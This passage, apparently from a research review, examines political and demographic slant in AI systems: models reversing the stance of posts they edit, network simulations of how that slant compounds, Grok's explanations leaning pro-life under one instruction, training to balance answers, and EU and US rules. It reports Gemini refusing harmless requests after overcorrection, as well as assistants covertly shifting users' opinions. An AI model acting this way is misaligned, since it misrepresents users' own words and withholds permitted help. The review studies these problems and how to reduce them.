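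The classifiers mislabel about 18% of human tweets on feminism, so some of these reversals are probably errors. But such errors can hardly explain why Gemma reversed 61% of posts in one direction and 0.4% in the other.

Some reversals happened because a model missed the irony. One tweet mocked a warning about melting ice as "SO ALARMING" and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral, a French model, rewrote it as a sincere warning about the climate. Tone may explain other shifts. Gemma's edits favoured both Clinton and Trump, which looks more like a general tendency towards approving language than a preference for one party.

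Tone is also a problem for the measurement. If tweets against feminism tend to be rude, a politer version will resemble the tweets in favour, even if its position is the same. The score is only the classifiers' confidence that a text is in favour, so a clearer sentence can score higher without expressing a stronger opinion. As a check, the researchers told Gemma to hold conservative or liberal views, and the scores moved as expected. That shows the classifiers respond to position, but not that they ignore tone. People would have to rate the edited posts to settle this, which the researchers suggest for future work.

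The slant of the models' edits only partly matched the slant of the statements they generated when asked about the same topics. Across models and topics, the correlation between a statement's score and the shift in edited posts was 0.41, so the statements account for about a sixth of the variation in the shifts. On atheism, the models generated favourable statements but tended to edit posts against it. An audit that only asks models for opinions could therefore miss the slant they add to other people's writing.

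### How the shift compounds

To estimate the effect on a network, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a model of social influence that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each person starts with an opinion between 0 and 1. In every round, they form a new opinion from a weighted average of their starting opinion and the opinions they see around them:

xᵢ(t+1) = λxᵢ(0) + (1−λ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t))

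Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion in round t, and Wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j. Stubbornness, λ, is the weight people give to their own starting opinion. The function f is the AI edit, which changes the opinion that others see. Its simplest form is

f(x) = mx + (1−m)ν

where ν is the opinion that the AI leaves unchanged and m is how much of the original opinion survives. If m is 0.8, every post moves a fifth of the way towards ν. The effect is the same as giving everybody an extra, invisible neighbour who always holds opinion ν.

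Suppose the average opinion is 0.45, slightly against a proposal, with ν = 0.8, m = 0.8 and λ = 0.2. Editing everyone's posts once raises the average opinion they express by 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.45) = 0.07, which is the one-off bias. Readers partly adopt what they see, so their average opinion rises to 0.506 after one round. The AI then edits posts that already reflect this shift, and the average rises to 0.542 after the second round and 0.565 after the third.

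The rise eventually stops because people keep giving some weight to their starting opinions. If everyone is equally stubborn and has as much influence on others as others have on them, the long-run shift is the one-off bias multiplied by

(1−λ) / (λ + (1−λ)(1−m))

In the example, this is 0.8 / 0.36, or about 2.2. The long-run shift is therefore about 0.16, so the average crosses the midpoint and settles at 0.61. Without the AI, it would have stayed at 0.45.

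The result depends heavily on stubbornness, as the same example shows with other values of λ.

| Stubbornness (λ) | Multiplier | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.47 |

The network amplifies the bias only if m(1−λ) is greater than λ, which in this example means stubbornness must be below 0.44. Above 0.44, the long-run shift is smaller than the one-off bias.

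The total shift can shrink even when the multiplier grows. If the AI keeps 95% of each opinion instead of 80%, the multiplier rises from 2.2 to 3.3, but the one-off bias falls from 0.07 to 0.0175. The total shift is then 0.06, much smaller than at 80%.

### Simulations on real networks

Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated the process on part of Twitter's real network, with about 81,000 users and 1.8 million follower links. They replaced the simple formula for f with curves estimated from Gemma's actual edits. In the main comparison, 60% of users had the AI edit every post, and the others never used it.

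When the researchers simulated opinions on abortion in a population that leaned against it, the average opinion stayed against it without AI and became more favourable as more people used AI. The long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. It was largest when the population was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the smaller side. Simulations on networks from Facebook and Google Plus gave similar results.

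The figure of 8.9 is the highest ratio across many settings, not a typical result. In the simple formula, the multiplier can't exceed 1/(1−m), where m is the share of the original opinion that an edit keeps. A value of 8.9 would require m to be at least 89% and people to have very little attachment to their starting views.

### Real users and the model's assumptions

The main simulations assume that the same people always use AI, but real users change their habits. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, used detection software to score 995,629 LinkedIn posts from 0 to 1 for AI use. They followed 44,936 authors, typically for about four months, and found that 15% raised their average score by at least 0.1 and 14% lowered it by at least as much.

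Tsirtsis and colleagues tested two changes to their model. When people with strong opinions used AI less, the average opinion moved further in the AI's direction. When disagreement made people less stubborn, the average moved less far, although lower stubbornness increases the shift in the simple formula. The outcome therefore depends on who uses AI and when, which researchers would have to measure on a real platform.

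The simulations also apply the AI's edit in full in every round, on a single topic. Most people don't write about abortion that often, and they can reject edits they dislike. On LinkedIn, 1.6% of posts by the fifth of authors who used AI most were about politics, compared with 5.9% for the fifth who used it least. AI therefore seems to edit political posts less than other posts, at least on that site. LinkedIn has also withdrawn the feature that inspired the editing experiment, after more than two years.

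The model leaves out readers who might challenge a one-sided post or trust its author less, and news from outside the network that can change opinions. It also keeps everyone's connections fixed. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) points out that most earlier research has the same limitation, because it studies people who are already talking to each other. If AI makes it easier for people to talk with those they disagree with, they might hear from both sides more often.

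Other omissions could make the model's estimates too low. It leaves out the effect of an edit on the writer's own opinion, though slanted writing assistants shift their users' views. It also gives edited and unedited posts equal influence. Wu and colleagues found that an author's posts received 1.5% more reactions and comments for each 0.1 increase in the AI score, or about 16% more over the whole scale. Most of this increase came from the posts being longer and containing fewer links. If AI-edited posts reach more people, they could have more influence than the model assumes.

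The original Friedkin–Johnsen model has done well in experiments with groups of people, but nobody has tested the AI version on a real platform. The AI version explains how a small slant could grow, but its numbers are not a forecast.

### One instruction in Grok's "Explain this post"

A platform can also add a slant when people read posts. X's "Explain this post" button prompts Grok for background on another user's post. X has published the instructions behind this feature, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could reproduce it through xAI's API. They requested five explanations for each of 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts and got 1,170 one-sentence claims. GPT-5.4 classified each claim as for abortion, against it or neutral.

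For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most claims supported the position and 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated answers, the researchers estimated that Grok supported pro-life posts 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones (95% interval 9 to 38).

The published instructions include four guidelines on content, and the researchers removed each in turn. Only the guideline to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" significantly increased the slant, adding 20 points to the gap in support. ("Based" is internet slang for boldly unconventional.) Without that guideline, the remaining slant was not statistically significant, although a small one could still exist.

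The guideline doesn't mention abortion or tell Grok to take a side. The pro-life direction probably came from what Grok, or the pages it found through search, treated as the mainstream view. An instruction that looks neutral can therefore create a slant that reading the instruction or auditing the training data wouldn't reveal.

The audit covered one topic and 78 posts, all from about 2016. It used the API, whose answers can differ from an app's. But comparing versions with and without one sentence directly tests cause and effect, which most audits of finished products don't do.

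### The share of public text that AI writes

Posts and articles that people write with AI can later become training data. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that 24% of text pages in Common Crawl contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, after correcting for detector errors. The share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

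AI-generated text is more common in new material. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled websites published between 2022 and 2025 for *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. Detection software classed about 35% of new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, according to their project page, *AI on the Internet*.

Developers filter the pages they collect, so the share of AI text in a training corpus may differ from the quarter measured across web pages. In *The uneven rise*, the AI share was 29.5% on .com pages but about 6% on pages from US universities and government bodies. It was 11.6% on the sites with the most important incoming links and 27.5% on the least connected sites. A developer who prefers well-known sites would therefore collect less AI text.

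*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) puts the share of AI-assisted papers in PMC, a large archive of biomedical research, at 89% by the end of 2025. Researchers used AI for 68% of paragraphs in discussion sections, compared with 32% in methods sections. A slant could matter more in discussions because that is where researchers interpret their results. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) found that sites made up mostly of AI text rank highly in search results, where both readers and chatbots can find them.

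### Whether public writing is becoming more alike

If many people use the same few models, their writing may become more uniform. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the complexity of writing varied in Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts. After ChatGPT's release, the variation fell in all three. It had already been falling in the abstracts, but then fell almost three times as fast. On Reddit and in the abstracts, months with more AI text tended to precede falls in variation, but there was no significant link in local news.

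The researchers also had three models polish texts written before ChatGPT. This reduced the variation in complexity by 21% to 50%, depending on the model and the type of text. The content seemed to stay the same, with a standard measure of similarity in meaning above 0.95 out of 1 in 87% of cases. But that measure can miss a reversed opinion, because two sentences that differ only by the word "not" share nearly all their content.

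Other studies find less uniformity, or find that it began earlier. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined 44 years of papers from a leading conference on human–computer interaction. Vocabulary had become more varied and sentence lengths varied as much as before, but papers from 2021 to 2025 shared about a tenth more four-word phrases than those from the previous decade. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) tested how well software could identify scientific authors' native languages from their English. The task became harder over time, but the largest drop in accuracy came before chatbots, when machine translation improved around 2016.

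These findings can all be true because the studies measured different things. Writers can use a wider vocabulary while their sentences become more alike in complexity. Dolezal and colleagues found that ideas became less varied as AI text increased, but found no significant loss of variety in style. According to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, the AI texts were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than human texts, and scored 107% higher for positive sentiment. But Wu and colleagues found that on LinkedIn, authors' AI-assisted posts were very slightly less positive than the same authors' other posts, so the more positive tone of AI text may come partly from who uses AI and for what.

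*AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* found that AI rewriting made coverage of a story more varied when the existing articles were similar, but less varied when they already differed. For slant, uniformity of ideas is probably a greater concern than uniformity of style, because a corpus can lose a minority opinion while its style stays the same.

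### When training on generated text strengthens a skew

A model that learns from another model's output may inherit its omissions. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) attributes part of this to the limited size of any sample. A view found in 1% of texts has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 randomly chosen texts. If it is absent, a model trained only on those 100 texts won't learn it, and later models trained only on that model's output can't recover it. Larger samples make such losses rarer.

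Chance losses don't favour either side of an evenly balanced dispute, but a consistent bias can grow each time a model is trained on another model's output. In the earlier tax example, a temperature of 0.5 turned 60% support in the training texts into 69% in the model's output. A second model trained only on that output and sampled at the same temperature would produce 84% support, and a third trained on the second's output would produce 96%.

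Fresh human text limits this growth. If half of every new corpus is human text that stays 60% supportive, support settles at 75% instead of approaching 100%. If models write only a quarter of the corpus, support settles at about 64%. Both figures assume that people's own opinions don't move towards the models' in the meantime, although Tsirtsis and colleagues warn that they could.

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested how repeated training affects a stereotype. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 27,752 human-written biographies covering 28 professions equally. They then had the model write new biographies, trained it on those, and repeated the process for five rounds. After each round, they measured how much the model's accuracy at recognising a person's profession differed between men and women.

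When the model wrote continuations of real biographies, the score for this gap rose from 13.2 to 15.8 in the first round and reached 19.4 by the fifth. General knowledge hardly changed in the first round, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the early increase.

The paper describes the increase as consistent, but when the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round and fell back to 13.5 by the fifth. By then, the model scored about the same as random guessing on a general knowledge test. A model that has lost much of its ability may treat men and women more equally simply because it makes more mistakes about both.

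The researchers also restarted from an earlier version of the model in each round, so that only the generated text carried over. This made the increase smaller and less steady for continuations. For whole biographies, the final gap was 18.9, larger than without restarts, perhaps because the model kept more of its general ability. Restarting therefore does not reliably prevent the skew from growing.

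Political slant doesn't always grow when models are trained on generated text. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) trained small models over 20 generations on a growing mixture of generated and human text. They used tweets by US senators and varied the share that was left-wing. When the tweets were strongly left-wing or strongly right-wing, the generated text became more moderate over time. A moderate left-wing lean grew, while a moderate right-wing lean shifted to the left-wing side.

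A pull towards a single, somewhat left-wing point would produce all of these results. That point would play the same role as ν in the formula for edited posts. Repeated training would then strengthen or weaken a skew depending on where the human text starts relative to the models' default, so the same process could reduce one skew while increasing another.

The amount of generated text in the training data also matters. In one collection of tweets, Kovač and colleagues found almost no loss of quality or variety when models wrote a sixteenth of the added text. The losses grew as that share rose to one half, then levelled off. The researchers did not report a similar threshold for political lean. Their models were also small, with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

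The changes also stayed largely within each type of text. When the researchers trained models on a mixture of Reddit posts, tweets and Wikipedia paragraphs, the properties of one source rarely affected what the models wrote in the style of another. If larger models behave the same way, AI text that accumulates on small commercial sites would mainly change how later models write pages for such sites.

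## What reduces the skew or its influence

A developer can try to remove a skew from the training data, correct the model afterwards, or only warn the audience. Corrections to models have the best measured results, but researchers have mostly tested their effect on the models' output, not on readers' opinions.

### Changing or disclosing the data

Rebalancing means removing examples from the larger group or repeating examples from the smaller one. *GLEaN* (Ding, Bent and Wendell, 2026) cites work by Maluleke et al. showing that a balanced training dataset can correct demographic skew in generated pictures.

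Political text is harder to balance. To equalise the left-leaning and right-leaning documents that Ceron and colleagues counted in OLMo 3's main corpus, a developer could discard about 43% of the left-leaning ones or use each right-leaning one about 1.8 times. But the two groups tend to cover different subjects, so the corpus could still be lopsided on each subject even if the totals were equal. The developer would also delete or repeat many neutral documents that the classifier had mislabelled as left-leaning or right-leaning. The effect of this balancing on the model's answers is unknown.

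Filtering works best when the unwanted text is easy to recognise. The five-word matching that Waight and colleagues used could find copies of Chinese state media on ordinary web pages, but it would also catch pages that quote an official statement in order to criticise it. Removing every match would leave a model with much less training text on some political subjects. The Llama 2 experiment tested only the effect of adding scripted news, so it doesn't show how much removing such news would help.

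Developers who rebalance or filter training data must decide what the data should match. Two developers could therefore agree on every count in a corpus and still disagree about whether to alter it.

Disclosing the training data avoids that decision, because outsiders can then judge the data. Ceron and colleagues could measure the political balance of OLMo's fine-tuning data only because its developers had published the data. The drawback is that competitors can see the data too. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but a list of sources would not reveal the content's political balance.

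Developers who want to correct a demographic skew may also need data on people's ethnicity, religion or political opinions, and EU privacy law restricts the use of such data. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, lets developers of any AI system process it when strictly necessary to correct certain biases. The exception doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias, and it covers only bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or cause illegal discrimination, so a mild political slant might not qualify.

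### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Post-training can correct a slant without changing the training data. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) used rewards to reduce what they call covert political bias, in which a model treats the two sides differently without stating an opinion. For example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity on request, but when the researchers made the same request about Islam, it declined to make "a blanket attack" and offered to criticise particular doctrines and movements.

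The researchers had a language model pick about 500 topics with a clear left-right divide in American or Western politics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote two answers to the prompt "Tell me about [topic]", one as a secret left-wing activist and one as a secret right-wing activist. In both roles it had to appear neutral and avoid false claims. The two answers marked the ends of a scale for that topic.

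Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, answered the same requests during training. Gemini rated each answer from 1 (left-leaning) to 5 (right-leaning) by comparing it with the two examples, and separately rated how helpful it was. The reward was the product of two numbers:

| Answer | Reward for balance | Reward for helpfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and helpful | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Mildly slanted but helpful | 2 | 3 | 6 |
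| Balanced but evasive | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted but helpful | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Broken or useless | any | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the numbers prevents the model from earning a high reward by giving noncommittal answers. Another 500 training requests were about how good or bad a particular policy, movement or politician was. For these, the reward depended only on helpfulness and ranged from −4 for the least helpful answers, such as refusals, to 2 for direct and thoughtful ones.

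To test the result, the researchers chose 50 pairs of opposing topics, such as socialism and capitalism or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. They asked each model to praise and criticise both topics in each pair, using five wordings. GPT-5.5 then compared the two answers using a list of 38 techniques, some of which concern emotional tone. For example, an answer might say that one politician "evolved" and another "flip-flopped". This comparison gives the sentiment score below, and a separate rating of each answer gives the helpfulness score. The last column shows results from a test that Anthropic developed.

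| Model | Sentiment score | Helpfulness score | Anthropic's even-handedness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after the training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

This is a large improvement from about 1,000 training requests, but 61.5% is still well short of full balance. A model would get that score if the judge saw slight bias in 77% of the pairs and none in the rest. Three other AI judges gave the trained model between 45% and 60%, and no people rated the answers. Grok 4.1 Fast, which the table leaves out, had an average sentiment score of 47.4% but beat the trained model on two of the five wordings.

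The second measure averages the helpfulness of all the answers, so Phan and colleagues' name for it, "helpfulness consistency", is misleading. A model that fully helped one side and refused the other would score 50%, the same as a model that half-helped both. Anthropic's test compares the two sides, so the rise from 82% to 98% is better evidence of equal help.

The training also affected behaviour it had not targeted. The researchers had Qwen choose between US policy proposals and placed its preferences on a scale where leading Democrats score about −9 to −12 and most of the Republicans about 10. Qwen's score moved from −8.1 to −5.0, closer to the centre but still on the Democratic side. In another test, the researchers used Qwen's choices to estimate how many lives in one racial group it would trade for lives in another. On average, the value it placed on other groups differed from the value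 it placed on white people by a factor of about 38 before the training and about 3 afterwards.

One drawback is that a model trained to be equally helpful may help anyone write one-sided material. After training, Qwen refused none of the requests in Anthropic's test, down from 4%. The method also covers only single answers, mainly about American disputes, so it would miss a model that gradually adapts to a user's politics over a long conversation.

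Instructing a model takes fewer resources than training it, but instructions may improve balance while reducing helpfulness. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses in its own app, the sentiment score rose from 39.3% to 50.8% and the helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. Newer models are not reliably better. The average of the two scores was 64.7% for GPT-5 and 57.2% for GPT-5.5.

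### How OpenAI and Anthropic define success

OpenAI's evaluation, *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), scores one answer at a time. It uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded anywhere from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. A language model checks each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, intensifying it, presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. A chatbot does well if its answers have few faults and those faults are mild.

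Anthropic's evaluation, also from 2025, compares answers to matched requests from opposite sides, such as essays for and against the same policy. A model succeeds if it helps both sides equally well, or declines both when a request is unacceptable. Anthropic separately records how often the model refuses and how often it mentions opposing arguments.

Each method can miss a fault the other would find. An essay supporting one party may look fine until someone compares it with a shorter, more grudging essay for the other party. A model that lectures everyone would do well in a paired comparison but badly on OpenAI's measure. Anthropic's test can also miss differences in framing. The untrained Qwen scored 82% on that test but only 20.9% for sentiment.

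OpenAI estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. That figure covers all responses, including the many about recipes, homework and code, so the rate among answers about politics could be much higher.

### Equal treatment and false balance

The main objection to this kind of training is that equal treatment can mislead when the two sides are not equal. Phan and colleagues' test pairs the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker with Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist. It also pairs "systemic racism" with "rugged individualism", though the two are not close counterparts. If the evidence against one side is stronger, a model that criticises both sides equally has to soften one criticism or exaggerate the other.

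Phan and colleagues reply that a strong opinion is not necessarily a bias. Someone who hates cats is not biased against cats if they dislike all animals equally. On this view, a model should apply the same standards to both sides, even if it reaches different verdicts. The researchers also say that their training affects only the contested gap between left-wing and right-wing accounts and leaves points of consensus alone.

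This reply is convincing for style, because a model can describe both parties' statements with the same verbs and add caveats to both without distorting the facts. It is less convincing for the researchers' rewards, because these favour the midpoint between two deliberately slanted accounts. If the left-wing account is closer to the evidence on one topic and the right-wing account is closer on another, the midpoint is wrong on both. None of the tests measured whether the trained model's answers were accurate.

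The midpoint also depends on the examples. If Gemini slants its right-wing examples less strongly than its left-wing ones, the supposed centre moves to the left. The researchers checked for this with another AI judge but have not tried human-written examples. They accept that the midpoint of a dispute may not be the consensus position. They suggest developers could aim for the views of a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group that studies an issue and recommends a policy. That would give the target more democratic legitimacy, but an assembly can also be wrong about facts.

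### Rewriting prompts for pictures

Software can reduce stereotypes in pictures by adding details such as sex and ethnicity to a prompt before it reaches the image model. This needs no access to the model. Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, tested the approach on DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stability AI Core. They generated 1,200 pictures from 100 short prompts about nationalities, occupations and personal qualities, and used GPT-4o to score the pictures for stereotypes. They then used a language model to rewrite the prompts to include more diversity and realistic context.

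The stereotype score fell by 69% for occupations, 61% for nationalities and 51% for personal qualities. These figures probably overstate the method's effect, because the same list of stereotypes guided both the rewriting and the scoring. They show that the image models followed the new instructions, but scoring with a different list might have revealed remaining stereotypes.

Pictures from the rewritten prompts were often more generic and sometimes fitted the original prompt less well. In interviews, 17 people compared them with pictures from the original prompts. They valued inclusiveness, but often found the stereotypical pictures closer to what they expected. Tuning an image model on users' ratings could therefore bring the stereotypes back.

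A system that adds diversity without regard to the subject can make historical errors, as Google's Gemini did in February 2024. Users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 got pictures that included Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Other pictures showed America's founding fathers as people of colour. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and restored the feature in stages from that August.

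Google said that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. A varied set of people is a reasonable response to "a doctor", which could mean any doctor in the world, but the founding fathers were specific people, and Gemini's pictures misrepresented them. A better system would first have to distinguish prompts about specific historical people from prompts that could describe anyone.

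Google's later image models don't necessarily overcorrect. Balestri's audit of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image found very little racial variety.

### Labels and lessons for the audience

Labels on AI-generated text are meant to make people more careful, but they leave the slant in place. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) tested labels on 1,601 Americans, who read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, others read that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

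The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. About 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far opinions moved, how accurate the message seemed or whether people wanted to share it. This is strong evidence that labels don't fail only because people overlook them. The result may not apply to every label, since "expert AI model" sounds more authoritative than a plain "AI-generated" tag.

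A label can also make readers doubt accurate work. In experiments with nearly 5,000 people in Britain and the United States, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that labeling a headline AI-generated made it seem less accurate, even when it was true or a human had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling the headline false.

An authorship label doesn't show readers which way a text leans. General warnings also failed to reduce the influence of slanted writing assistants, while naming the side a chatbot favoured worked better. But a regulator would need an agreed measure of slant before requiring such a label.

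Teaching people about a model's biases can change their attitude to AI. Ding and colleagues used Stable Diffusion XL to generate many pictures of people in 40 occupations and social roles, then combined the pictures for each role into a single portrait. They showed either these portraits or a table of the same biases to 291 people in the United States. Participants' trust in AI output fell by about 0.6 standard deviations. The portraits were as effective as the table and took less time.

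That is a large change, but the researchers measured it right after the lesson, and participants may have guessed what the researchers expected of them. They did not test whether the lesson made people less likely to absorb a stereotype from the next set of pictures, which a media-literacy course would need to achieve.

### What European law covers

The EU's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A companion app that sends messages begging a user to stay might count as manipulative, but an extra minute of chatting is unlikely to count as significant harm.

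Other parts of the Act require disclosure. Chatbots must identify themselves as AI unless this is obvious. Companies that generate text, pictures, sound or video must add a mark that software can detect, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), breaking these rules can cost a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) and the July 2026 amendments.

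| Rule | Date it applies |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Disclosure duties, including marks in the output of new systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Marks in the output of systems already on sale before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Stricter rules for AI intended to influence elections | 2 December 2027 |

The duty to label text covers only AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and it doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A news article that a journalist checks needs no label, even if the model's slant remains. The amendments also weakened a duty on AI literacy. Companies must support it among their staff but no longer have to ensure that anyone reaches a particular level, and the duty never covered the general public.

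Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that an unintended slant, such as the one they found in models that edit posts, remains legal under the EU's AI Act. Developers must document how they test general-purpose models, but it is unclear whether they have to test for slanted editing. Developers of the largest models must also reduce "systemic risks", which the researchers think cover illegal, false or discriminatory content but probably not a slight lean. The stricter election rules apply only to systems intended to influence votes. The paper describes the Act as not yet in force, but it entered into force in August 2024, although some of its rules apply only later.

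The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is more promising. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risks, including negative effects on civic discourse and elections. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that judges would count biased edits as a systemic risk, because they are neither false nor a clear violation of human rights. They also doubt that the EU would enforce the rules against large American companies.

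The Digital Services Act can also be read more broadly, because it lists effects on civic discourse separately from illegal content. An effect could therefore count even if every post is lawful and nobody intended it. The AI Act's ban on manipulation likewise covers techniques whose objective or effect is to distort behaviour, though it still requires significant harm. The EU has also shown some willingness to enforce its platform rules, fining X €120 million in 2025.

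Tsirtsis and colleagues accept that slanted AI features could fall under both laws if they were proven to affect opinions or votes, so the outcome may depend on evidence about real platforms. Experiments with writing assistants suggest that such an effect is possible. But a platform's lawyers would probably cite the field experiment on basic income, in which eight weeks of covert argument hardly changed opinions.

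### American rules for government purchases

The United States has no comparable federal law on slanted AI output, but it sets conditions for the models the government buys. President Trump signed an executive order against "woke" AI in July 2025, and that December the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply it in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The guidance contains two principles. Truth-seeking means models should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. Ideological neutrality means they should be nonpartisan and should not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas".

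These principles can conflict. Phan and colleagues cite a study by Fulay et al. in which training models to be truthful also made them lean left. If the tests of truth were fair, a developer would have to give up some accuracy to remove the lean. If the tests favoured left-wing claims, correcting them might improve both accuracy and neutrality. An agency can't tell which is the case from a political-balance score.

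The neutrality principle also forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's output unless the user asks for them. A slant that a model picks up from its training data is not intentional in the ordinary sense. Such a model might still fail the broader requirement to be neutral, but an agency would find that harder to prove than a written instruction to favour one side.

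Government Executive (2025) reported that the memo prompted agencies to review and modify existing contracts, and gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their internal rules. In a May letter, the Department of Energy (2026) stated that agencies must enforce both principles when they buy language models. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that raised concerns about a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, lists the "unbiased AI principles" among their complaints.

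The General Services Administration issued its contract language at the start of October, ahead of formal rulemaking. The language included some of the changes that industry groups had requested and took effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Later that month, the Pentagon sent its buyers guidance supporting the two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). These rules cover only government purchases, but a company that doesn't want to maintain two versions of a model may apply them to the one it sells to everyone.
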